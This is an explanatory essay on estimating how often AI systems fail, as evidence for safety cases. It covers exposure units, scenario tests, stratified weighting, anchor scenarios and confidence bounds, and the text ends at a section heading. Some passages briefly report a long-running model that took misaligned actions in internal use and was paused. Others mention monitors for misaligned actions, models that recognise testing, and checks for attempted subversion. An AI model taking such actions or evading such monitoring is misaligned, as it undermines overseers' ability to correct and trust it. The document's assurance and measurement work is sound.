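# Estimating How Often AI Systems Fail: Repeated Scenario Assessments as Evidence for Safety Cases

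## What a failure frequency is and why a safety case needs one

The failure frequency of an AI system is the number of times it produces a defined failure, divided by the number of occasions on which it could have. A developer can use this figure as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives nearly the same definition of a safety case and adds that the argument must be defensible.

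*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where they were used before developers applied them to AI. Assurance in those industries had meant following design rules for a product. After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. Under a safety case, the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the developer gives a convincing argument that it is safe. Critics of this method say it can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works, although most practitioners consider it effective.

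Every safety case needs an objective, a statement of what "safe enough" requires, and an objective often contains a probability. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per year that the system causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask whether the probability of catastrophe over a deployment window (the period for which the system will operate) stays below a threshold such as 0.1%, and they recommend lower thresholds for more severe outcomes. If the system could cause the harm, a developer who adopts such an objective must estimate how often that harm, or a failure that leads to it, will happen.

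### Counting failures against exposure

Suppose a company gives access to its document store and e-mail to an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. The failure of interest is that the agent sends a confidential file to someone not authorised to receive it.

Counting this failure requires a written rule for recognising it. The rule must settle whether it counts if the agent pastes two paragraphs of the file into a message instead of attaching it, or if the recipient had permission last month but has since lost it. A more awkward case is a message that the agent sends but the company's mail filter blocks. thezvi argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter commentary on OpenAI's training guidelines, that an incident should count from the moment of intent or an attempt, even if something prevents it. Counting attempts measures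 the agent's behaviour, while counting files that reach the wrong person measures the agent and the filter together. Safety engineers settle such questions by drawing a system boundary, which Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes as a line between the system, usually the parts of the world under the designer's control, and its environment. If the filter is inside the boundary, a blocked message need not be a failure of the system, though it is still useful evidence about the agent.

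Now suppose that the company reports two failures. If the agent attempted 200 tasks, it failed in 1 of every 100, but if it attempted 200,000, it failed in 1 of every 100,000, a rate a thousand times lower. A reader who has only the count cannot tell whether the agent fails often or rarely. The reader also needs the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the failure could have occurred.

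Exposure must be measured in some unit, and the choice of unit can greatly change the failure frequency. Suppose an agent leaks a file twice in a test of 1,000 tasks, each 40 assistant turns long (a turn is one response or action by the model). Only 50 of the tasks involve both a confidential file and an outgoing message.

| Unit of exposure | Occasions | Failure frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant turns | 40,000 | 1 in 20,000 turns |
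| All tasks | 1,000 | 1 in 500 tasks |
| Tasks with a confidential file and an outgoing message | 50 | 1 in 25 such tasks |

All of these figures are correct. The last one is the most informative about how the agent handles confidential files, but predicting the number of leaks in a year from it also requires knowing how many such tasks the agent will do that year. The per-task figure is easier to apply, but it is also easier to misapply because it changes with the mix of tasks.

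The failure frequency per task also depends on the task's length. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If the agent in the table kept its frequency of 1 in 20,000 turns while its tasks grew from 40 turns to 400, its frequency per task would rise from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 50.

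The expected number of failures in a period is the failure frequency multiplied by the exposure in that period:

expected failures = failure frequency × exposure

At 1 leak in 100,000 tasks, an agent that handles 50,000 tasks a day leaks a file about once every two days. If the company expands its use to 500,000 tasks a day and the frequency stays the same, it should expect five leaks a day, ten times as many as before, even though the agent is no worse. In practice, growth also brings new users and new kinds of task, which may change the frequency.

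The same arithmetic connects a per-task frequency to an objective stated over a period. If tasks fail independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *np* when *np* is small. To keep the chance of any leak below 0.1% over one million tasks, the company would need a frequency of about one in a billion tasks. Ten million tasks would require about one in ten billion, because the required frequency falls in proportion to the number of tasks. Few companies would hold an ordinary confidential file to such a strict standard, but it would not be unreasonable for a catastrophe.

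A failure frequency also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. Long explains that engineers normally assure a system for a stated set of environmental conditions, the "operational design domain", and usually for intended rather than adversarial use. An estimate from ordinary office requests therefore does not cover an outsider who writes to the agent to trick it into releasing the file. If the company expects such attempts, it must count them as a separate exposure with its own frequency.

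### Two kinds of scenario assessment

Developers often cannot wait to count failures in real use, so they use scenarios, which are described or recorded situations in which the failure could occur. In one scenario for the file-sending agent, a manager might ask it to send the salary file to "Anna in finance" when the address book holds two Annas, one of whom has left for a competitor. "Scenario assessment" can refer to two quite different ways of using this description.

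In a scenario test, the developer gives the agent the request in a copy of the company's environment and lets it act. A grader (a person or another model) then checks what the agent sent and to whom. If the agent picks the wrong Anna in 9 of 300 runs, its failure rate in that scenario is 3%. In an expert scenario rating, people who know the company and its systems read a description of the scenario and judge, without running the agent, how often it would happen, perhaps once in 1,000 tasks.

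The test shows how the agent behaves in a situation the developer built, but the 3% doesn't measure how often two Annas turn up in an ordinary week. The experts can estimate that, and can also assess situations too dangerous or expensive to stage, but their estimates are opinions about the world rather than observations of the agent. The developer can multiply the experts' estimate by the test result. If the situation arises once in 1,000 tasks and the agent fails in 3% of such cases, this one scenario contributes about 3 leaks per 100,000 tasks. If the experts' estimate is off by a factor of ten, this figure will be off by the same factor, however many times the developer runs the test.

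In July 2026, OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of environments in which a long-running model had misbehaved. The company had paused access to the model after limited internal use revealed failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In the replays, the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all of the missed ones to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the safeguards helped in those environments. How far a result applies beyond the tested scenarios depends on how they were selected, and OpenAI selected these because the model had already misbehaved in them, so the result does not estimate how often failures would occur in ordinary use.

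Expert judgement is an accepted part of safety work, but the examples in the AI literature do not extend to asking experts how often a described AI failure will occur. Clymer and colleagues note that regulators often rely on the judgements of human experts, and compare this to one day relying on AI advisors. Buhl and colleagues include expert consultation among the evidence in their sketch, with the methodology and the experts' names on record, but they use it to determine which capabilities would be dangerous.

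Both kinds of assessment need repeating. A round is one complete scoring of the scenarios on one date with one version of the system. Within a round, a developer runs each scenario many times because a model can respond differently to the same request. An agent that fails the two-Annas scenario 3% of the time would still most likely pass a single run. Several experts rate each description because one person's guess doesn't show how widely informed people disagree.

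Further rounds also help keep the estimate current. The model, its safeguards and the work people give it change, so an old estimate may no longer describe the system in use. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and would require a reassessment before a developer extends the deployment window. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for a stated amount of capability improvement, after which the developer must prepare a new case. Experts may also revise their ratings after seeing real incidents. OpenAI's July experience is a reason to revise the scenarios too, although changing them makes the new score harder to compare with the old one.

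### Why "it cannot do this" stops being enough

A developer does not need a failure frequency if it can show that the system is unable to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. A red team, thinking like attackers, lists the ways users or the AI system could cause the unacceptable outcome. It then designs proxy tasks, which are easier or safer than the real strategies and chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies. For the argument to hold, the system must still fail the proxy tasks after the developer has trained it to do them. The developer must also argue that this training would have brought out the ability if it were there, that the system will not acquire the ability during deployment, and that the red team's list is comparable to what real users will think of.

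A large advantage of this argument is that, if it is sound, exposure hardly matters, because a system that cannot do something will not do it even in ten million tasks. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases for 2024 systems could rest on this argument, since the safety frameworks developers had already published relied on capability thresholds.

The inability argument fails for the file-sending agent because the company bought it to read files and send messages, and the failure requires only those two abilities. Removing its e-mail access would restore the argument but make the agent less useful. The argument fails in the same way for dangerous capabilities, but later. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required that systems reaching "High" capability, enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment.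 In August 2026 OpenAI said it had determined that its Astra models may have a "critical" level of cyber capability, and it applied its strictest security safeguards to work that involved them. That possibility is enough to defeat an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the system lacks the capability.

The remaining options are to argue that safeguards will stop the harm or that the system will not try to cause it. Clymer and colleagues call these control and trustworthiness arguments, and they depend on different failure frequencies. In a control argument, the developer conservatively assumes that some models and users pursue the best harmful strategy they have, so what matters most is how often such an attempt gets past the safeguards. How often the model attempts harm unprompted matters much less. In a trustworthiness argument, the frequency of unprompted attempts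 is almost all that matters, because the developer must show that a system capable of harm behaves as intended and will continue to do so in deployment.

Neither argument can rule out failure entirely, as the inability argument did. An agent that leaked nothing in 1,000 tasks might still leak once in 5,000. Clymer and colleagues warn of "black swans", inputs too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to appear in deployment. They also warn that the test environment can differ from the real one. A claim about failure frequency has to account for both problems.

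### Practice in late 2026

Developers have begun to use the term "safety case" for their own procedures. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

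Most of the requirements are procedural. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, describes a dissent report in which another team member looks for holes in the safety case, a veto for each senior reviewer, and an automatic pause in training when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Two other requirements are closer to measurements, but neither is a failure frequency. One is a monitoring system with high recall, meaning that it catches a large share of misaligned actions. The other, which The Indian Express reports, is a set of "blocking thresholds" for models that recognise when they are being tested. A monitor with 99% recall misses one misaligned action in a hundred, so the number it misses each year depends on how many the model attempts. The outline by thezvi adds alignment evaluations, worst-case stress tests and a heading on residual risk, but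 it also sets no numerical limit on how often a model may fail.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. It says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to external release. At each stage, the company evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This standard requires a judgement but sets no failure rate. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work would complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess four claims, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are yes-or-no statements, including that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Even a claim of zero attempts must come with the number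 of sessions it covers, because none in a hundred is much weaker evidence than none in a million.

Other proposals from the period also base their thresholds on other measures. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want to limit how capable systems may become, based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. They would decide whether to cross the first limit mainly by whether people can still monitor the model. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, and that the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

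Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that there is no mature science of risk assessment, and that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects such cases to rest on unprincipled judgement and to yield to commercial pressure. A failure frequency with a stated rule and a stated exposure answers a small part of this objection, because an outsider can check the count. It does not address his separate worry that someone might steal a model its developer never deployed. The count will also usually be zero for the most serious failures.

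## Choosing and fixing the set of scenarios

An outsider can check a failure count only if the developer decided what to count, and in which situations, before running the tests. A developer who chooses scenarios after seeing results can raise or lower the measured failure frequency without changing the system. To prevent this, the developer first writes the failure rule, then chooses the unit of exposure, describes how people use the system, divides that use into groups, finds scenarios for each group, and finally freezes the set under a version number.

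### From the failure rule to a frozen set

The failure rule has to cover runs that end without a clear success or failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses the example of a customer-support model that answers billing questions. A conversation starts with a new billing dispute and ends with an adequate answer, a handover to a person, the customer giving up, or a preset limit. The rule must state whether a handover is acceptable and how to classify an unfinished conversation. It also needs a severity level, because otherwise an awkward phrase would count as much as a data leak. Zhao grades failures by severity and counts only those at level 3 or above, which might include materially wrong billing advice or the disclosure of private account details.

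These boundaries also define the unit of exposure, which determines how to draw a sample. If the unit is the task, the developer must draw tasks at random from the logs. Drawing turns at random would select a 400-turn task ten times as often as a 40-turn task, so the set would overstate the share of long tasks.

The next step is to describe the operational profile, the distribution of situations the system encounters in real use. Software engineers have long used such profiles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to self-driving cars and treats an operational design domain as a profile without the probabilities. For an agent that handles company files, the domain would include requests from outside the company, and the profile would add that these make up, say, one task in fifty.

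The assumed profile can greatly change how reliable a model appears. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) varied the mix of two reading-comprehension tests, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 90.9% and 55.2%. A simple weighted average gives GPT-4o 87% if nine tenths of its tasks resemble the first test, and 59% if only one tenth do. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was much less sensitive to the mix. These profiles were illustrative and had not been measured in real use.

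The developer then divides the profile into strata, groups of situations that do not overlap and together cover all use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends grouping tasks of similar difficulty, using features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and whether the evidence the model needs is available. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, build strata by combining conditions. They combine rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night into eight strata, and assume that the failure probability is roughly constant within each.

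Strata built this way multiply quickly. Four yes-or-no features of an office task give 16 strata, and ten give 1,024, which is more than most developers could test properly. Splitting a stratum makes sense only where the failure rate or the consequences probably differ between the resulting parts.

The developer samples or writes scenarios for each stratum and needs more than one wording of each. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models may be less sensitive, but the developer should still use the wordings and formats that people actually use, in roughly the same proportions.

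Freezing the set means recording everything that could change the count: the text of each scenario, the files and address book it starts from, the number of runs, the failure rule, and the profile with its date. Zhao recommends separate version numbers for the failure rule and the grader, because changing either can change a service's measured reliability even when the service stays the same. Even a small correction to a scenario should produce a new version of the set.

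### Where the scenarios come from

Of the common sources of scenarios, only a simple random sample of real use can be used to estimate how often a system fails without reweighting. If 5% of real tasks are long, about 5% of the sample will be too, and the share of sampled tasks that fail estimates the share that fail in use. *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, 2005) describes statistical testing of this kind as the only direct way to evaluate reliability, provided the tests represent operational use and someone can recognise a failure. Logs of real use have gaps, however, because privacy rules may exclude some conversations and users report only some of their problems.

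Experts can write scenarios for situations that the logs do not contain, including dangerous ones. However, the number of scenarios they write on a subject reflects their interest and imagination, so we cannot infer from a set with 40 scenarios about bribery and ten about mistaken addresses how often either comes up. Reweighting can correct this if the developer knows how common each stratum is, but it cannot correct for experts who write harder cases than the ones people bring, because it does not change the mix of cases within a stratum.

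A failure rate is hardest to estimate from scenarios that a developer selected because they once caused failures. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each of 1,000 scenarios. One run of each produces about ten failures, and the developer keeps those ten scenarios as a test set. If the developer runs each of them once more without changing the agent, it should expect only 0.1 failures and may believe it has fixed the problem. If instead the agent always fails in ten of the scenarios and never in the rest, the same procedure gives a failure rate of 100%. The true rate over the 1,000 scenarios is 1% in both cases, but the developer cannot determine it from the selected set alone.

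Such a set is still useful for checking whether a known problem has returned. A developer can also focus on likely failures and still get a valid estimate of how often the system fails, if it plans the selection in advance. Zhao describes importance sampling, in which the tester runs failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and reduces their weight by the same factor. The tester must know how likely each case was to be selected, and every case that could fail must have had some chance of selection. A collection of memorable incidents rarely meets either condition. OpenAI has compared scenario sources by checking their predictions against later use.

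### Weighting failures by use

When a developer tests some strata more heavily than people use them, it can recover an overall frequency by weighting. Zhao and colleagues give the formula for driving scenarios, and it applies equally to an AI agent:

failure frequency = sum over all strata of (share of use × failure rate in the stratum)

Suppose a developer runs 3,500 tests of an agent, covering ordinary requests, long agent tasks and hostile requests, in which someone tries to make the agent misbehave. The developer takes each category's share of use from its logs.

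| Stratum | Share of use | Failures in test | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 95% | 1 of 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.0475% |
| Long agent tasks | 4.9% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 0.049% |
| Hostile requests | 0.1% | 150 of 500 | 30% | 0.03% |
| Total | 100% | 161 of 3,500 | 4.6% (pooled) | 0.1265% (weighted) |

The pooled rate of 4.6% is all failures divided by all runs. It is about 36 times the weighted rate of 0.13%, because hostile requests make up a seventh of the test but only a thousandth of real use. At 50,000 tasks a day, the pooled rate would mean 2,300 failures a day and the weighted rate about 63.

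A developer can also misjudge its progress by relying on the pooled rate. If it prevents half of the failures on hostile requests, the pooled rate falls from 4.6% to 2.5%, but the weighted rate falls only from 0.127% to 0.112%. Tripling the number of hostile runs without changing the agent raises the pooled rate to about 10% and leaves the weighted rate unchanged.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows the same effect in a system that tells dogs from cats. The system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. With Germany's approximate ratio of three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have reached this figure by weighting their results to match that ratio.

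Some parts of a weighted estimate are less certain than others. In the agent example, one failure among the ordinary requests supplies more than a third of the weighted rate, so the estimate needs an interval around it. The developer should also report the rate for each stratum alongside the total, because a company that expects many attacks needs to see the 30% failure rate that the total obscures.

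### Estimating the operational profile

The shares of use are estimates too, and several proposals from 2026 model them with explicit probabilities. *More Agents, More Reliable?* estimates each share as an interval from a usage log, using the imprecise Dirichlet model, a method for cases where nobody can defend a single prior belief about the shares. If *n* of *M* logged requests belong to a stratum, its estimated share lies between *n*/(*M* + *s*) and (*n* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* is the weight given to prior belief. With *s* = 2 and two hostile requests in a log of 2,000, the share lies between 0.1% and 0.2%. At the upper end, the weighted rate in the agent example would rise from about 0.13% to 0.16%. With 200 hostile requests in a log of 200,000, the interval has almost no width. The interval covers only uncertainty about prior belief, and there is further uncertainty because chance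 affects which requests reach the log.

Counting how often each combination of conditions occurs in a log is impractical when an environment has many interacting conditions. Wiesbrock starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things in the environment and their properties, and adds probabilities to it. The modeller specifies how common each condition is by itself and how conditions depend on one another, for instance that it is warmer in summer than in winter. Algorithms then complete the joint distribution, from which the tester can draw representative scenarios. The modeller does not have to fill in a table of probabilities for every combination or revise the tables whenever a condition changes.

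The dependencies can matter a lot. Suppose that 10% of an agent's tasks involve a confidential file and 20% involve a recipient outside the company. If the two were independent, 2% of tasks would involve both. But employees mostly keep confidential files inside the company, so the true share might be 0.3%. In that case, a model that assumed independence would give the riskiest stratum nearly seven times its proper weight.

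Herd and colleagues update their estimates from field data and allow for doubt about which situation a piece of evidence belongs to. If there is a 70% chance that it was raining when a detector missed a pedestrian, they count 0.7 of a failure towards the rainy situations and 0.3 towards the dry ones. A developer could do the same with log entries when it is unclear whether they are hostile.

These methods are more developed for transport than for office work. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation, and Herd and colleagues use a synthetic case and a camera-based object detector. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) knew of only two recent studies that explicitly used an operational profile to test machine-learning components. Zhao proposes updating profiles for language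 models from operational records and targeted data collection, but describes validating the whole approach as an open research task. The requests a general-purpose agent receives are far more open-ended than the situations a train meets on a track, and users change their habits as they learn what the agent can do. Attackers are even harder to model because they repeat whatever works.

### More faults found need not mean lower reliability

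Carmakers have faced the choice between random and deliberate testing for years. They can drive a car through a representative mix of conditions, but they would need millions or billions of miles to show that serious accidents are rare enough. Most prefer to stage difficult scenarios, which reveal more faults per test. Zhao and colleagues object that reliability depends on how often each fault causes a failure in use, so the number of faults found is a poor measure of it. A search for difficult cases may mostly find faults that almost never cause failures.

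Their main evidence comes from E. Adams's study of large IBM software systems. Adams found many "5,000-year bugs", faults that each caused a failure about once every 5,000 years on average. Littlewood reports that these made up more than 60% of the faults, and Zhao and colleagues repeat that figure, but Zhao's 2026 paper gives about one third. The argument holds with either figure. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such bugs prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one bug that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

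Other software data support this. Littlewood notes that the average time between Windows failures rose from about 300 hours to about 3,000, even though the program grew and contained more faults. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) discusses two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later had almost no failures in operation. Fenton and Neil had no data on testing effort, but they suggest that testers had examined those modules thoroughly and removed their faults. A long list of discovered faults may therefore be a result of thorough testing.

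Developers still need deliberate stress tests. In the agent example, 3,500 requests drawn at random from real use would include only three or four hostile ones and about one failure among them, so the developer would learn very little about an attack that succeeds 30% of the time. An average over use also ignores severity, and a rare failure that could kill people can matter more than all the common ones. The number of copies in use matters too. If the 5,000 years are years of operation for one copy, 10,000 copies running continuously would together encounter each such bug about twice a year.

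Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to show when each method does better. Suppose a system has one fault that causes failures in a fraction *q* of real situations, and testers remove it completely once they see it. After *t* random tests, the expected failure probability is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ. Now suppose the fault affects only one of *n* equally tested strata, and each test in that stratum reveals it with probability *d*. The expected failure probability after *t* tests is then *q*(1 − *d*)ᵗᐟⁿ.

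Dividing tests equally among strata is better than random testing at finding faults concentrated in rare situations, but worse at finding faults in common ones. With 1,000 tests and ten strata, each stratum gets 100 tests. If a fault affects 30% of the cases in a stratum that makes up 0.1% of use, 1,000 random tests miss it 74% of the time, while 100 tests in the stratum will almost certainly find it. If a fault affects 1% of the cases in a stratum that makes up half of use, random testing misses it less than 1% of the time, but dividing the tests equally misses it 37% of the time.

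In the model, a repair removes the fault and introduces no new ones, which is optimistic for AI systems. Wiesbrock points out that nobody can find the line of code that made a neural network mistake a cat for a dog. Retraining may correct the answer on that picture but change the answers on others, so a developer who repairs a failure found in a stress test has to measure the overall failure frequency again. It is sensible to do both kinds of testing, but to count stress test results toward that frequency only as part of a stratum with a known share of use.

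### Frozen, rotating and anchor scenarios

Using the same scenarios in every round makes the rounds easier to compare, since a change in the score cannot come from a change in the scenarios. Over time, though, users start asking for different things, developers fix the particular failures the set exposed, and the scenarios may leak into training data. After a few rounds, a low failure rate may show mainly that the system handles those scenarios well.

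A benchmark can stop matching the abilities of current models within weeks. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) chose questions about Taiwan so that a group of models frozen on 24 August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October its public leaderboard listed 108 models, of which only 29 scored within that range and 22 scored above it. The questions still ranked the models sensibly. A frozen set of failure scenarios could likewise still show which of two versions is better after it no longer reflects the difficulty of current use.

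Replacing the whole set every round would keep it representative, but the developer could no longer tell whether a change in the results came from the system or from the new scenarios. Educational testers have the same problem because they must replace questions that pupils remember. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes how they change most of the questions but keep some "anchor items" constant so that results from different years share a scale. It notes that scores were not comparable between the first two versions of a model leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although a partly shared benchmark could have linked them.

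A developer can apply this to failures by keeping some scenarios as anchors and replacing the rest with fresh samples of real use. The fresh scenarios provide the current failure frequency, and the anchors help explain why it changed. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 of each every quarter, and 20 of each fail in the first round. If 20 anchors and 40 fresh scenarios fail in the second round, users have probably begun to bring harder tasks. If 40 of each fail, the system has probably become worse. If only five anchors fail while the fresh failures stay at 20, training or repairs may have targeted the anchors.

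Anchors work best where failures are fairly common. At a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, a thousand ordinary requests would produce half a failure on average, too few to detect even a doubling of the rate. The 500 hostile requests in the earlier example would reveal a doubling at once, but they provide little evidence about ordinary requests. Most research on anchors concerns capability scores, where models get many questions wrong, and its methods may not work well for rare failures.

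Even for capability scores, anchors can become unstable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) checked ten benchmarks used as anchors in its price index for AI services. It could test nine of them across models from different calendar years, and six worked differently for newer models than for older ones, even after adjusting for overall ability. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) therefore removes anchors with unreliable estimates before linking two periods, and gives more weight to anchors with more responses.

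The number and spread of anchors also matter. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined two versions of a test by the organisation METR that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. For seven systems measured on both versions, doubling the old score corresponded to multiplying the new one by about 2.3, so shifting the logarithmic scores by a constant would not have aligned them. Another pair of benchmarks had six models in common, and the paper estimates that 23 models would be needed to detect a 10% departure from a simple shift. It recommends choosing anchors in advance, from across the range of earlier scores and from different families of models.

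New systems can also move beyond the range that the anchors cover. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) generates new items near the limit of what the model can handle and places them on the existing scale. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that old data cannot extend the scale in this way, because if every earlier model failed a group of questions, their results do not show which of those questions are harder. Likewise, if no version has ever failed any of a group of scenarios, the results do not show which are closest to causing a failure.

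A developer can also link two sets by running the same system on both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models as anchors in this way, which is rarely possible with human test-takers because few people can answer every question. If last year's agent fails in 2% of the old scenarios and 4% of the new ones under the same conditions, the new set is twice as hard for that agent. To make this comparison, the developer has to save the old model, with its tools and settings, before replacing the scenarios.

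## From scored runs to a frequency with honest uncertainty

An agent that fails in 2 of 1,000 tasks has an estimated failure frequency of 1 in 500. But an agent with a true frequency of 1 in 200 would have about a one-in-eight chance of failing at most twice in 1,000 tasks. A developer who reports a count should therefore also report the range of true frequencies that could plausibly have produced it. That range depends on the number of failures and on how many of the runs supply independent evidence.

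### Intervals around a count

If each of *n* runs fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of failures *K* follows the binomial distribution:

P(*K* = *k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When a failure can occur at any moment in a continuous exposure, such as hours of operation, the Poisson distribution fits better. With a failure rate λ per unit and an exposure of *T* units, it gives:

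P(*K* = *k*) = e^(−λ*T*) × (λ*T*)ᵏ / *k*!

For rare failures the two distributions almost coincide, with λ*T* in place of *np*.

An exact 95% interval contains the values of *p* that are reasonably consistent with the observed count. Its lower end is the value at which *k* or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the value at which *k* or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For the agent that picked the wrong Anna in 9 of 300 runs, the estimate is 3% and the interval is 1.4% to 5.6%. For the agent that leaked a file twice in 40,000 turns, the Poisson interval spans a factor of about 30, from 1 in 165,000 turns to 1 in 5,500.

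Many evaluators use a simpler interval, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for tests with many questions. It is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error of a pass-or-fail score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This works well for capability tests, in which models get many questions wrong, but badly for rare failures. With 2 failures in 1,000 tasks, this interval runs from −0.08% to 0.48%, while the exact interval runs from 0.02% to 0.72%. With no failures, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to fail.

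The weighted frequency of 0.1265% from the earlier example of 3,500 tests also needs an interval. For the stratum of ordinary requests, which had one failure in 2,000 runs, the exact interval is from about 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 360. Even with the other two strata held at their estimates, the total could be anywhere from 0.08% to 0.34%, or between 40 and 170 failures a day at 50,000 daily tasks. More tests of ordinary requests would narrow this range far more than additional hostile tests would.

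Sometimes a developer needs a single number that is never zero, for instance to calculate by what factor a prediction missed. The Jeffreys estimate provides one:

estimated frequency = (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1)

Here *N* is the number of runs. The formula gives the average of the possible frequencies after the data have updated a standard prior named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses it to compare predicted and observed frequencies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, because a zero count would otherwise make the ratio infinite or undefined. When *K* is zero, however, the estimate mostly reflects the size of the test. No failures in 1,000 runs gives about 1 in 2,000, and no failures in 100,000 gives about 1 in 200,000, even if the same agent produced both results.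 The developer therefore needs an upper bound on the frequency to support a safety claim.

### The rule of three

The bound for a test without failures takes only a line of algebra. The probability of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

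To claim with 95% confidence that the failure frequency is below 1 in 100,000, a developer therefore needs about 300,000 failure-free runs. For 99% confidence, the developer needs about 460,000. If one failure occurs in *n* runs, the 95% bound rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 474,000 runs to make the same claim. The bound also assumes that the grader would have recognised a failure.

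The best-known use of this arithmetic is a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which calculated how far self-driving cars must drive to show that they match American drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer was 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) revisits the study and explains that 95% confidence means this long a test would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures if the true rate were above the bound. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which nobody can calculate without a prior belief about the rate.

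An agent can satisfy the claim and still be likely to fail the test. If its true failure frequency is 1 in 200,000, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a frequency of about 1 in 2.8 million. A developer who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs either an agent that fails far less often than claimed or a longer test that tolerates a few failures.

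The developer has to make that plan before the test. Suppose a developer discards each test that contains a failure and starts again with the same agent. An agent that fails exactly once in 100,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing a single test but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten, so the developer must count all ten tests.

### Fifty runs of one scenario are not fifty scenarios

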